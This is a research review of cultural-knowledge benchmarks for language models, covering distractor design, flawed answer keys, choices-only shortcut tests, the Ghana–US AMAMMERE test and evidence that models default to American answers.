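Each student began with a situation that might surprise an American and turned it into a question with four options. GPT-3.5 Turbo then answered the question. The student saw the answer and the model's confidence in it, edited the question and tried again. One group worked from a fixed list of editing strategies. For the other group, a language model drafted the question and GPT-4 suggested specific edits.

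One strategy on the list is to replace an option with the American habit. The example is a question about when children typically start drinking alcohol in Germany, with the options 14, 16, 18 and 21. The keyed answer is 14, and 21 is the American answer. A model that picks 21 has very likely applied an American rule to Germany. The strategy doesn't help explain the other wrong answers. A model that picks 16, for example, may have mistaken a question about habits for one about the law, since Germans may buy beer at 16.

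The instructions also told students to write three wrong answers that would fit another culture better, such as that of the United States. This is difficult, and two of the wrong answers in the instructions' own example don't meet the requirement. The example is about a question that Chinese employers often ask female job applicants. The correct answer is "What is your marital status?" One wrong answer is "What is your educational background?", which employers in China surely ask too. Another is "What is your favourite food?", which would be an odd interview question in any country.

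Revision made the questions harder. On questions that students wrote without GPT-4's suggestions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 48.9% on the first drafts to 37.5% by the tenth revision. GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 60.9% to 50.0%, although the students had seen only GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers. On the finished set, the nine models scored between 37.7% and 72.2%. They averaged 70% on the questions about American culture and 53% overall. One would expect this gap if American distractors caused much of the difficulty, since an American habit can't be a wrong answer to a question about American habits. However, there were only 16 American questions, so much of the gap may be due to chance, and models may also know more about the United States.

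These scores are from early 2024 and are little guide to how current models perform. The comparison was also biased at the time, because students kept editing until GPT-3.5 Turbo struggled, which lowered its score relative to the others.

A larger problem is that a question can become harder without requiring more cultural knowledge. The editing strategies include adding "not" to the question and changing "often" to "sometimes". One of the hardest items asks what counts as vegetarian in India. Three options give different definitions, one of which excludes eggs, and the correct answer is "All of the above". A model that knows all three definitions can still get the item wrong by choosing the most common one.

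In another hard item, about etiquette at company dinners in Korea, the correct answer is to look away from elders while drinking. Most models instead chose holding the glass with both hands "when a younger person is pouring". Chiu and colleagues consider this option subtly incorrect because people owe the gesture to someone older. The distinction is fair to test, since age matters in Korean etiquette. But the student who wrote the item explained that using both hands isn't necessarily bad manners for the older person, so the distractor describes an unnecessary gesture rather than a clearly wrong one.

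### Distractors that are also correct

When question writers revise a question to make a model fail, any edit that does so counts as a success, even one that turns a distractor into a second correct answer. Questions written without a model can also have two correct answers, which is easy to overlook when one is more general than the other.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *The GaoYao Benchmark*, when they extended BLEnD from 16 to 34 cultures. One of their questions is what young people in Malaysia usually drink at nightclubs. Local annotators answered "beer" and "carbonated drinks", and the researchers accepted both. Suppose an item has "beer" as its key and "Pepsi" as a distractor. Checking "Pepsi" against the key alone wouldn't rule it out, because Pepsi isn't a kind of beer. But it is a carbonated drink, so a model that picks it has given a more specific form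 of an accepted answer.

The check therefore has to compare each distractor with every accepted answer, including those that don't appear among the options, and reject it if either one includes the other. "Pepsi" fails because an accepted answer includes it, and "alcohol" would fail because it includes an accepted answer. "Coffee" would pass. BLEnD used GPT-4 to apply the same principle, whereas Liu and colleagues added a human check. Both methods can only compare a distractor with answers that someone recorded. The GaoYao team used three annotators for each new culture. If 20% of people would give a particular answer, there is a 51% chance that none of three annotators will think of it.

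They also tested whether their version was harder than the original on the 16 shared cultures, using a selection of BLEnD's templates:

| Model | BLEnD | GaoYao's version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 78.5% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.1% | 57.3% |

On the original items, the small Qwen model did better than one with almost 30 times as many parameters. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the old format allowed shortcuts, which their version removed. That may be right, but besides making new distractors, they had a language model reword the questions and options with idioms and more complicated syntax. A small model might do worse on such wording without knowing any less about the 16 cultures. Testing the models on the new distractors with the old wording would separate the two effects.

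Using a language model to write distractors can introduce defects. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 12 general benchmarks for defects, and also compared MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a harder version with distractors written by language models. Implausible distractors appeared in 7% of MMLU questions and 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, and the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22%. In one physics question, the answer marked correct was "zero", but the model-written distractor "does not change" was also correct. Models scored lower on such questions partly because they could choose a correct answer that was marked wrong.

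BLEnD prompted GPT-4 for filler options that make sense as answers but "cannot be an answer from any country". These demands conflict for most everyday questions, so the filler may be a correct answer somewhere or easy to rule out. For example, if people could plausibly eat a food at a stadium, people somewhere probably do, and a food that nobody eats there is easy to discard.

A more direct way to find second correct answers is to ask people to rate the plausibility of each option separately. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024), in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, did this for 250 questions from two commonsense benchmarks, collecting 5,000 independent ratings, an average of 20 per question. For more than 20% of the questions, the option rated most plausible was not the one marked correct.

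When Palta and colleagues read these questions, they found more ambiguity, and more options that didn't fit the question, than in the rest. Language models had low accuracy on them, and their scores varied widely. Some apparent failures of common sense are therefore disagreements with a doubtful answer key. The study doesn't report how common such questions are in cultural benchmarks, but the method would work well there if the raters came from the culture in question. For the herb item, Greeks would rate oregano, black pepper, cumin and epazote, and the item would be rewritten if black pepper's rating came close to oregano's.

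Local raters are expensive, so a cheaper check could narrow down the questions that need them. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replace all the distractors with names of unrelated cities. The options for the nightclub question might then be beer, Lisbon, Denver and Osaka. If several models still don't choose the keyed answer, the key or the question may be flawed, and a person should review it.

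This check can't find a second correct answer, because it removes the distractors that might be correct. It also fails where cities are plausible answers, as in a question from *K-Viscuit*, a test of Korean culture, about which region is traditionally known for growing ginseng.

### Options that give the answer away

The opposite defect is a distractor that nobody would choose. Song and Park cite a rule of thumb from educational testing that each distractor should attract about 5% of test-takers, except on questions that more than 90% answer correctly. For a cultural test, the relevant test-takers are people or models that don't know the place, because the questions are supposed to be easy for locals. A distractor that none of these test-takers picks might as well be left out.

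When a model can guess the answer to a question, a common reason is that the options don't belong together. *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation* (Park, Baek and colleagues, 2025) describes K-Viscuit, a set of 657 questions about photographs. GPT-4 Turbo drafted the questions, with instructions to make the four options very similar, and native speakers selected and corrected the drafts. For a picture of a sweet, the options are *yugwa*, *yakbap*, *maejap-gwa* and *yakgwa*. All four are Korean, so knowing that the picture comes from Korea doesn't help, and the model has to recognise the sweet.

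Another question shows an old map, and two of its four options are "Medieval European Map" and "Ancient Roman Map". The other two have Korean names, so a model can rule out the first two from cues that the test is about Korea. Drawing every option from the same culture, as the sweets question does, avoids this problem, but then the question can't test whether a model would confuse Korea with another country.

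The correct answer can also stand out by its form. Test-makers tend to word it more carefully, which makes it longer, and a machine-written wrong answer may differ in style from the short answers people typed. *Global PIQA* limits such clues by using pairs of nearly identical options.

A general check for giveaways is the *choices-only test*, in which the model sees the options without the question. If it does clearly better than chance, the options contain information about which one is correct. Song and Park use a variant that keeps the layout of the prompt but replaces every word of the question with a blank marker, so an unfamiliar prompt format can't account for the change in score.

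However, a high score on this test doesn't always indicate a defect. Balepur and colleagues give the example of a list of Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, because the other three are hard to recycle, and answer that question correctly. Unlike picking the odd one out, inferring the question requires much of the knowledge that the item is meant to test.

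To distinguish shortcuts from correct answers reached by inferring the question, Balepur and colleagues had three strong models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet) choose an answer from the options alone and guess the question. Another model then judged whether the guess meant the same as the real question. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if the models pick the right option but guess the question wrong. The best judge model agreed with human annotators on 82% of items.

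The difference was largest for TruthfulQA, a benchmark about popular misconceptions. Models answered 83% of its questions correctly from the options alone, but only 6% counted as shortcuts. A high choices-only score can therefore greatly exaggerate the problem. The 6% may be somewhat too low, though, because a model that saw the benchmark during training could recognise the options and recall the question, which would look the same as inferring it. Balepur and colleagues found 47% of TruthfulQA's questions online.

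Removing the shortcut items did not change the ranking of ten models, but removing items with two or more writing errors, such as ambiguous wording or implausible distractors, moved some models by up to two places. On general benchmarks, badly written questions therefore seem to affect model rankings more than giveaways in the options do.

Balepur and colleagues did not examine cultural benchmarks, and the method would have to change to work on them. From the choices black pepper, cumin, epazote and oregano, a model can easily guess that the question is about seasoning, but nothing in the list points to Greece. The model might guess that the question is about pizza and choose oregano. That guess gets the topic nearly right but leaves out the setting, which is what makes oregano correct. On a cultural item, a guess should count as a match only if it includes the right setting.

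Test-makers can also prevent the problem by writing pairs of questions that have the same options but different settings and different correct answers, like FORK's soup questions. A model that sees only the options has no basis for changing its answer between the two questions, so it can get at most one right, however much the wording favours one option.

Even this design doesn't rule out an association between an option and the name of a place. CulturalBench used such associations to match options to country names, and its rule would probably find oregano too. A choices-only test can't detect them because it removes the country's name along with the rest of the question. Showing the model only the options and the place name would measure how well it can answer from such associations alone.

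## One test in full: the same questions in Ghana and the United States

Acquaye and colleagues built AMAMMERE, a test named after the Akan word for culture. It can measure a model's knowledge of local answers separately from its use of them. Each question has four options: a correct answer and a distractor from Ghana, and a correct answer and a distractor from the United States. Each question also comes in three versions with the same options, one specifying Ghana, one specifying the United States and one specifying no country.

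### Building the questions

The researchers started with the 200 English questions whose official answers Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, expected other Ghanaians to reject. Of these, 77 came from CommonsenseQA, 53 from a test about social situations and 70 from a test of practical know-how. The researchers removed names, places and other signs of the setting to make the unspecified version, then added Ghanaian or American ones to make the other two. One question, about where people put money they are saving, uses "coins" in the unspecified version, "pesewas" in the Ghanaian one and "pennies" in the American one. Other questions include the country's name.

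The major crowdsourcing platforms don't operate in Ghana, so Acquaye and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and emails to institutions. In the end 140 Ghanaians and 101 Americans took part, in three rounds of surveys:

1. Volunteers read their own country's version of a question. They wrote a correct answer and a wrong one that would take some thought to reject. Their comments also led to 25 additional questions, for a total of 225. The researchers then edited the answers so that they all had a similar form.
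2. Volunteers who had not worked on those questions rated each answer from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The researchers took the highest-rated answer from each country as its key and the lowest-rated as its distractor. If the two countries' favourites were too similar, they moved down the list until they found answers that differed.
3. Between four and seven volunteers from each country saw the four options together and picked the best one for their own culture. A question stayed in the test only if at least 75% of them picked the answer that had the top rating in the second round. Fifty questions failed, which left 175, or 525 counting all three versions.

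For the coins question, the correct answers are a *susu* box, named after a Ghanaian form of small-scale saving, and a piggy bank. Both had an average rating of 5.0. The distractors are an *asanka* (a clay bowl for grinding food) and a wishing well.

The final vote fixes a weakness of BLEnD, whose annotators never saw the distractors. If a distractor had been nearly as good as the key, it would have split the vote. Three votes out of four, the minimum for the smallest panels, would be weak evidence on their own, but they confirm a choice that a separate group of raters had already made.

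The researchers used the lowest-rated answer as the distractor because they wanted a wide gap in plausibility between it and the key. They had found in parallel work that people often disagree about the answer when the gap is small. But this method discards most of the tempting wrong answers that they had asked volunteers to write.

### Five arrangements of the options

The researchers also varied which options the model saw:

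| Options shown | Coins question | What the arrangement isolates |
|---|---|---|
| All four | *Susu* box, piggy bank, *asanka*, wishing well | Which country's answer the model gives, and how this changes with the setting |
| Keys only | *Susu* box, piggy bank | The same choice without distractors |
| Ghanaian only | *Susu* box, *asanka* | Whether the model can pick the Ghanaian key when no American answer is available |
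| American only | Piggy bank, wishing well | The same for the American key |
| All four, without the question | *Susu* box, piggy bank, *asanka*, wishing well | Whether the wording of one country's answers attracts the model |

Two models might both answer "piggy bank" when the Ghanaian version lists all four options. The first was trained on no text about *susu* boxes. The second can identify a *susu* box but answers every question as if it were about the United States. With only the Ghanaian options, the first model guesses and is right about half the time, while the second picks the *susu* box.

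Both of those options are Ghanaian, so a model can't find the correct answer by picking whichever option sounds most Ghanaian, as it probably could on many BLEnD items.

### Llama3-70B's answers in 2024

Acquaye and colleagues tested eight models, all of them old by now. The best was Meta's Llama3-70B. With all four options, it chose as follows:

| Version of the question | Ghanaian key | US key | Ghanaian distractor | US distractor |
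|---|---|---|---|---|
| No question | 41.8% | 41.6% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Unspecified | 23.4% | 68.6% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Ghanaian | 60.0% | 33.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| American | 18.0% | 77.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Without the question, the model chose the Ghanaian and US correct answers equally often, so the Ghanaian answers were no less attractive on their own. When the model also saw a question that didn't specify the country, it chose the US answer about three times as often as the Ghanaian one, which indicates that it assumes a US setting by default.

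Llama3-70B's American default also shows in how little its answers changed when the question specified the United States. The share of US keys rose only from 69% to 77%, whereas specifying Ghana raised the share of Ghanaian keys from 23% to 60%. The model chose the Ghanaian key in 18% of the American versions and 60% of the Ghanaian ones. A model without a default might be expected to choose it in 39% of the unspecified questions, halfway between the two. Llama3-70B chose it in 23.4%, only 13% of the way from the American figure to the Ghanaian one, so it treated a question without a setting almost like a question about the United States.

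The results with only the two keys are similar. The model chose the Ghanaian key for 26% of the unspecified questions, 67% of the Ghanaian ones and 18% of the American ones.

With all four options, every model chose the US key more often than the Ghanaian key on unspecified questions. The preference was weakest in Llama2-7B, the smallest model of the older Llama 2 family, which chose the US key 44% of the time and the Ghanaian key 37%. Llama2-70B, the largest in the family, chose the US key 59% of the time, but it also answered 55% of the Ghanaian versions correctly, compared with 38% for Llama2-7B. A model with a stronger US default can therefore also adapt better to a Ghanaian setting. Llama2-7B picked distractors for 19% of the unspecified questions, so its weak default may only mean that it often couldn't tell either key from the distractors.

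RoBERTa-base preferred the US keys even without the question, by 35% to 25%. Some of this preference may come from the benchmarks the researchers had trained it on, as with the models tested on FORK.

### Missing knowledge or an American default

Llama3-70B picked the Ghanaian key 88% of the time when it was given only the Ghanaian options, compared with 60% when it was given all four. So on at least 28% of the questions, it chose the Ghanaian key over the Ghanaian distractor but gave a different answer when the US options were added. With all four options, it chose the US key on 33% of the Ghanaian questions and a distractor on only 7%. It seems that the model can identify the Ghanaian answer but falls back on the US one.

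There are two problems with this reading. The first is that adding options also hurt the model on American questions, where its score fell from 96% with the American options alone to 77% with all four. After the correction for guessing, the two-option scores are 75% for Ghana and 91% for the United States. The drops to 60% and 77% are then about 15 and 14 points, which is nearly the same. (The four-option scores include some lucky guesses too, but probably few, since the model rarely chose a distractor.)

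On this calculation, almost all of the 17-point gap between the countries existed before any foreign option appeared. That suggests that the model knew less about Ghana, and that a special pull towards American answers would explain little of the gap once the question specifies Ghana. The calculation is rough because the correction assumes even guessing, but it shows that the 88% figure isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

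The other problem is that the distractors were easy to reject. Even without the question, the model chose the Ghanaian key about four times as often as the Ghanaian distractor. It could do this because the options suggest the topic. A *susu* box next to a piggy bank suggests saving money, which an *asanka*, a grinding bowl, has nothing to do with. When the test offers only the Ghanaian options, the question about coins gives the same hint. Rejecting the *asanka* requires knowing what the word means, but not how Ghanaians save. The 88% may therefore overstate the model's knowledge of Ghanaian customs. The researchers did not test the two Ghanaian options without the question, which would have shown how much of the score depends on such hints.

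A harder local distractor would help. *AfriNORM* (2026), a pilot set of 65 questions about the norms of the Yorùbá, a people who live mainly in Nigeria, includes an answer based on universal common sense to detect models that default to it. It also includes a distractor that combines invented details with details from related situations in the same culture or a closely related one. A model that chooses the partly invented answer probably lacks the local knowledge, while one that chooses the universal answer may have it but not use it.

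The averages also don't show whether the model changed its answer between the two versions of a question. Llama3-70B was right on 60% of the Ghanaian versions and 77% of the American ones, so it could have been right on both versions of as few as 37% of the questions or as many as 60%. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) measures this directly with 1,700 pairs of questions that are identical except for the country, such as which agency releases its census numbers. Its strictest measure counts a pair as correct only if the model answers both questions correctly.

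They also have a less strict measure, which requires the model's preference to move towards the right answer on both sides. A three-billion-parameter model that they trained from scratch met this standard for 21% of the pairs. A second model, trained on the same texts with labels for their web address, country and continent, met it for 24%. These models are far smaller than Llama3-70B, so we can infer little about it from these figures. AMAMMERE already has the necessary pairs, so anyone with the models' individual answers could score it in the same way.

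### Where the questions and keys came from

Acquaye picked source questions to have different answers in the two countries, which makes sense for a test of defaults, since a question with the same answer in both can't reveal one. But the 69% applies only to questions picked this way. An American default would produce a smaller share of wrong answers across all the everyday questions that a Ghanaian might ask.

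The topics also come from American benchmarks. A test that Ghanaians wrote from scratch would probably have included customs with no American counterpart. Since the source benchmarks are public, the models' training data may include the original questions and official answers. Where the American volunteers' favourite resembles the official answer, some of the models' preference for it could come from memorising the benchmark. The test without the question doesn't rule this out, because a model may need the question to reproduce a memorised answer.

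The volunteers were mostly young. Many of the Ghanaians came from the Greater Accra region, around the capital, and many were Akan or Ga-Dangme. More of the Americans came from the Northeast than from any other region. Acquaye and colleagues acknowledge that the answer keys may reflect the views of majority groups. The vote could have excluded customs of older or rural Ghanaians from the keys.

The Ghanaian and American versions differ in gendered wording as well as setting. After feedback on an early survey, the researchers used "he" or "she" in the Ghanaian questions and gender-neutral wording in the American ones. This probably has little effect on an answer about coins, but it could affect answers about family roles.

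A more important limit is that the paper does not report separate results for questions with explicit markers and questions with only implicit cues. Of the 350 questions with a setting, 200 have an explicit marker, such as "in Ghana", and 150 have only an implicit cue, such as "pesewas". The 60% score would not show if the model did well on the first group and badly on the second.

The instructions to the chat models make this distinction even less clear. Two of the three instructions named the setting, so a question whose only cue was "pesewas" could reach the model with an instruction to answer for a Ghanaian setting. The main results appear to be averages over all three instructions, since scores such as 5.33% and 2.67% are impossible on 175 questions but match 28 and 14 answers out of 525 (3 × 175).

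The researchers do report that Llama3-70B scored 74% on the American versions and 55% on the Ghanaian ones when the instruction didn't name a setting. If the main results are averages, the model must have averaged about 78% and 62% with the other two instructions, so naming the setting in the instruction seems to have added about four points for the United States and seven for Ghana. This is the closest the paper comes to comparing markers and cues, but the comparison isn't clean, because many of the questions already named the country.

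With the first instruction, the gap between the countries varied by topic. On housing, the model answered 16 of 19 American questions correctly but eight of the Ghanaian ones. On geography, it got seven of nine right for each country. Most of the questions (118 of 175) are about social customs and lifestyle, where it scored 70% on the American questions and 53% on the Ghanaian ones.

### Whether an American default is a mistake

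Choosing the piggy bank can be reasonable when a question doesn't specify a country, because far more English speakers live in the United States than in Ghana. If a model had to guess where each unspecified question came from, its best guess would always be the United States, so it would choose the US answer every time. The harm comes when a Ghanaian user asks a question without naming the country, as people usually do at home, and gets American advice.

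The multiple-choice format also prevents a model from asking users where they live or giving both answers, which might serve them best. Some models do this when they can. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of questions about likely cities and 32% of those about likely names when the prompt gave no cultural context. The paper uses the term *explicit–implicit localization gap* for the difference between a model's results when the prompt states a culture and when only the language suggests one. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese about the colour of a pumpkin, but it clearly had the relevant knowledge, because it correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

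### Defaults in newer models

AMAMMERE has been on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, since October 2024, but there don't seem to be published results for newer models. Other researchers have since measured defaults with different questions.

The closest design is in *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), which has 9,261 scenarios written from descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. Each scenario has two options, one that follows the norm and one that goes against it. In an Indonesian example, a guest hands over a birthday present, and the host either sets it aside or opens it right away. Three open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters chose the right option in 70% to 78% of cases when the prompt didn't name the country, and in 76% to 87% when it did.

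The first figures are well above the 50% expected from guessing, probably because many of the norms hold in a lot of countries. AMAMMERE excludes such norms by requiring each question to have different correct answers for the two countries, which makes it much easier to see when a model defaults to one country's answers.

The default was clearer when the models gave advice in their own words. When the question didn't name a country, the share of answers that fitted the local norm was 22 to 26 points higher for five English-speaking countries, including the United States, than for the rest. Naming the country reduced the gap to between seven and nine points. Arif and colleagues also compared the models' internal states with and without the country's name, and found that naming the United States changed them less than naming any of the other 74 countries. This supports the conclusion from AMAMMERE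 that models treat a question without a setting much like one about the United States.

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, tested 32 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro. They used 44 questions that don't mention a place, such as what the legal drinking age is, translated them into 12 languages, and let the models answer freely. A US answer doesn't always indicate a default, because the drinking age is 21 in Indonesia as well. They therefore define the bias towards the United States as

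*B* = (share of replies that include the US answer) − (share expected from overlap with local answers).

Across the 11 languages other than English, models included the US answer in 50% of their replies on average, compared with an expected 26%, so the average *B* was 0.24. *B* ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

A reply counts towards this figure even if it also includes the correct local answer. In 17.5% of replies, the models gave the local answer and unnecessarily added the American one, whereas in 6.5% they gave the American answer instead of the local one. Much of the measured bias therefore comes from these additions rather than from wrong answers. The bias was also only 0.07 for questions about leisure and culture, which are the closest to AMAMMERE's. However, these results come from languages other than English, where the language is a cue that the user isn't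 American, and an English question from Accra lacks that cue.

When Mor-Lan and colleagues repeated the test with the place stated, US answers made up a larger share of the remaining errors in the more accurate models than in the less accurate ones. So stronger models also make the mistake of giving an American answer to a question about another country.

The default is not American for every topic. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared metaphors generated with and without a stated culture. For death, the metaphors without a stated culture were closer in meaning to the American ones than to the Chinese or Indian ones. For success, they were closer to the Japanese ones than to the American ones, and for family there was no significant difference.

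*WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) evaluated three widely used models on real questions people had asked chatbots. Taking an American perspective unprompted was one of the models' four most frequent failings.

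## What the questions test besides remembered facts

A model that knows a country's customs can still get a question about them wrong. It may default to American customs, fail to work out what a custom implies, or misread the language of the question. To tell these failures apart, researchers have to change one feature of a question and keep the rest the same.

The questions in cultural benchmarks draw on four abilities:

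| Ability | Example | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a custom | What colour is the dress at a traditional American wedding? | The same question about several countries |
| Reasoning from a custom to a consequence | How many of these four presents would suit a Chinese friend's wedding? | A direct question about the custom, then a question that uses it as one step |
| Judging general commonsense in a cultural setting | Water freezes into ice when cooled. Is this true or false in India? | The same statement with different country names |
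| Understanding the language | The question about the wedding dress, in Farsi | The same question in two languages |

### Four tasks from 2024

Shen, Logeswaran and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Large Language Models for Cultural Commonsense*, made an early attempt at such comparisons. They tested eight models on China, India, Iran, Kenya and the United States, with four tasks:

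1. *Question answering.* The model fills a gap in a sentence about a country from a list of options, such as the side of the car on which Chinese drivers sit.
2. *Country prediction.* The model sees a statement about a custom with the country or people removed, such as "Nowruz is celebrated by ___ all over the world", and supplies the missing word.
3. *Verification.* The model judges whether a statement that holds everywhere, such as the one about freezing water, is true in a particular country.
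4. *Association.* The model picks the one country of the five where a universal statement, such as "Accidents can happen to anyone", is most likely to be true. Every choice is equally right, so a model without a preference would spread its answers evenly.

GPT-4 had these results in English:

| Task | US | China | India | Iran | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering, accuracy | 81% | 85% | 81% | 44% | 53% |
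| Country prediction, accuracy | 70% | 80% | 90% | 62% | 45% |
| Verification, accuracy | 87% | 88% | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| Association, share of choices | 59% | 20% | 8% | 1% | 12% |

GPT-4 judged universal statements equally well whichever country the question named, but its accuracy on customs varied by 41 points between countries. Its errors about Iran therefore seem to come from missing knowledge of Iran rather than confusion caused by the country's name. The name alone did lower the accuracy of the smallest Llama 2 model, which accepted 43% of the universal statements when the question mentioned the United States and between 26% and 32% when it mentioned one of the other countries.

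Verification is a weak test on its own, because all the statements were true. Falcon-7B, one of the smaller models, scored at least 99% for every country, which it could have done by accepting every statement. A model can also lose points for caution rather than a lack of common sense, as when Vicuna-13B rejected a statement about parakeets' metabolism on the grounds that metabolism depends on the species.

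The language of the question made a large difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 78% of the questions about the United States correctly in English but only 38% in Hindi, although both versions require the same knowledge. Some of the drop may come from the machine translation, or from the scoring, which looked for the exact answer in the model's reply. Asking in a country's own language didn't reliably help. GPT-4's question-answering accuracy rose from 44% to 51% when Shen and colleagues asked about Iran in Farsi, but fell from 53% to 45% when they asked about Kenya in Swahili.

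### Global PIQA's local and neutral questions

All those models are several generations old. *Global PIQA*, revised in 2026, makes a similar separation for far more languages, using a local set of locally written questions and a neutral set of translated ones. A model that does well on the neutral set but badly on the local one presumably understands the language but lacks the local knowledge.

The contributors came from over 65 countries and wrote the local set in 146 groups. Most were language researchers, and they received co-authorship instead of pay. The organisers asked each group for at least 100 items that an average native speaker could answer. One of each item's two solutions had to be clearly right and the other clearly wrong, but not so absurd that anyone could reject it.

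Most groups (128) drafted all their items by hand. Sixteen had a language model write first drafts, and two of these reported keeping 14.6% and 22% of the drafts after checking. The Tamil contributors also tried this but gave up because the drafts were "consistently inadequate".

The organisers labelled an item as culturally specific if it met at least one of three criteria:

- It uses words that don't translate well into English, such as the name of a dish or a local brand.
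- It describes a particular holiday, tradition, saying or piece of folklore.
- Its correct answer probably varies by region, because of local norms, laws or customs.

Only the last criterion requires the correct answer to depend on the setting. A question about how to cook a local dish can meet the first criterion even if the right method is the same everywhere. Such a question still tests local knowledge, but it can't reveal a default the way the question about coins in Ghana can.

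Contributors submitted 29,100 items. The organisers selected exactly 100 for each of 136 language varieties, taking culturally specific items first, and 59.9% of the final set is labelled culturally specific. Where a language had items to spare, they also dropped those whose two solutions differed noticeably in length, since length can reveal the answer.

For the neutral set, two English speakers wrote 109 questions about objects, space, time and simple counting. Google's Gemini models translated these into 131 language varieties, and native speakers corrected the translations. The organisers then dropped six questions that turned out to be ambiguous. One assumed a distinction between melting and dissolving sugar, but at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. The organisers also removed two questions about compass directions from the Ekpeye set, because Ekpeye, a Nigerian language,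 has no words for north, south, east or west.

Some closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, average more than 90% on both sets. Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model in the study, scores higher on the neutral set than on the local one after the correction for guessing, at 0.77 and 0.70. Its uncorrected average is slightly higher on the local set, at 84.9% compared with 82.4%, but the local questions have two options and the neutral ones four, so the local ones are easier to guess.

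The averages hide much lower scores in some languages. These are the best scores that any model achieved on each set:

| Language | Neutral | Local | Neutral, corrected | Local, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 92% | 72% | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| Plateau Malagasy | 95% | 76% | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Isoko | 60% | 96% | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Urhobo | 66% | 89% | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Idoma | 37% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.50 |
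| Ekpeye | 33% | 65% | 0.11 | 0.30 |

Lingala has the largest drop from the neutral set to the local one. With 100 items, the standard error of its local score is √(0.72 × 0.28/100), or about 4.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 63% to 81%. The correction for two-option questions doubles the standard error, giving a corrected local score of 0.44 with a standard error of 0.09. This is 0.45 below the corrected neutral score, with a 95% interval for the difference of about 0.26 to 0.64.

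Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, but it may explain part of it. Lingala has the most extreme result of the 126 varieties in both sets, and extreme results are usually partly due to chance.

The four Nigerian languages in the table are a bigger problem for the comparison. A model can hardly get 96% of the local questions in Isoko right without understanding Isoko, so poor understanding can't fully explain why the best neutral score is only 60%. The translated questions may be worded less clearly, or the Isoko contributors may have written easy items. *Global PIQA* acknowledges that the local sets vary substantially in difficulty. The Lingala contributors may likewise have written hard items. Native speakers' scores on both sets would help to decide between these explanations.

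Language is part of the problem for Ekpeye and Idoma. Native speakers had to change an average of 274 characters per question in the Ekpeye translations and 209 in the Idoma ones, compared with 25 across all languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tests language skill without asking about customs, by having models translate texts through a series of languages and back. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, scored 91.0 for quality on series of widely used languages and 75.4 on African and South American ones, where the next-best model scored 43.7. Translation tests writing as well as reading, so a model might understand a question better than these scores suggest.

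### Scores in developers' own documents

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), whose results Kellogg (2025) reposted in *Bluesky Thread*, lists an average of 93.4% on Global PIQA. A public *Global PIQA* leaderboard, which lists developers' own figures for 11 models, also ranks this score first, followed by Gemini 3 Flash (92.8%) and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus (89.8%). Gemini 3 Pro's score predates the revision of the benchmark, so it isn't strictly comparable with the results above.

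Newer documents tend to report other tests. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports 92.6% on a translated version of the MMLU exam questions but has no figure for Global PIQA. The results table on Google DeepMind's page for Gemini 4 includes no multilingual or cultural test. A comment in Hacker News' *System Card* thread lists three multilingual scores from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5: 93.2% on Global MMLU, 92.9% on MILU and 90.5% on INCLUDE. MILU and INCLUDE use questions from local exams and other regional material, which is closer to school knowledge than to customs.

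Models score lower when they have to recall facts without seeing any options, so scores above 90% on multiple-choice questions don't show that they have little left to learn about the world's cultures. *MSQA* (2026) tests models with short factual questions that come from local sources in 11 languages instead of translations. Of the 21 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest F-score, 68.7 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6.

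Claude Opus 4.7 scored 68.9 in French but only 11.3 in Chinese and 16.9 in Thai. *MSQA* attributes such differences to how much text about each place was in the models' training data, rather than to general fluency. That is plausible for many of the scores, but less so for Chinese, which is common on the internet. Such F-scores usually also fall when a model declines to answer, so some of the drop may come from declined questions rather than a lack of knowledge.

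### Whether a test can tell a specialised model apart

If a test measures knowledge of a culture, a model with extra training on that culture should score higher than an otherwise similar model. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) checked this for Portugal in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*. They compared Meta's Llama models with Gervásio, a version of Llama with further training on European Portuguese, at 8 and 70 billion parameters.

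The Tuguesice-PT paper argues that most cultural tests are too easy because a question that says "in Portugal" tells the model which culture to use. Nine students wrote questions for Tuguesice-PT without naming the country, and anyone who grew up in Portugal should be able to answer them. Adjudicators kept 327 questions, including one that asks what year the republican revolution took place. The guidelines required each answer to differ from the one people in other Portuguese-speaking countries would give, and preferred questions that ChatGPT and similar models got wrong.

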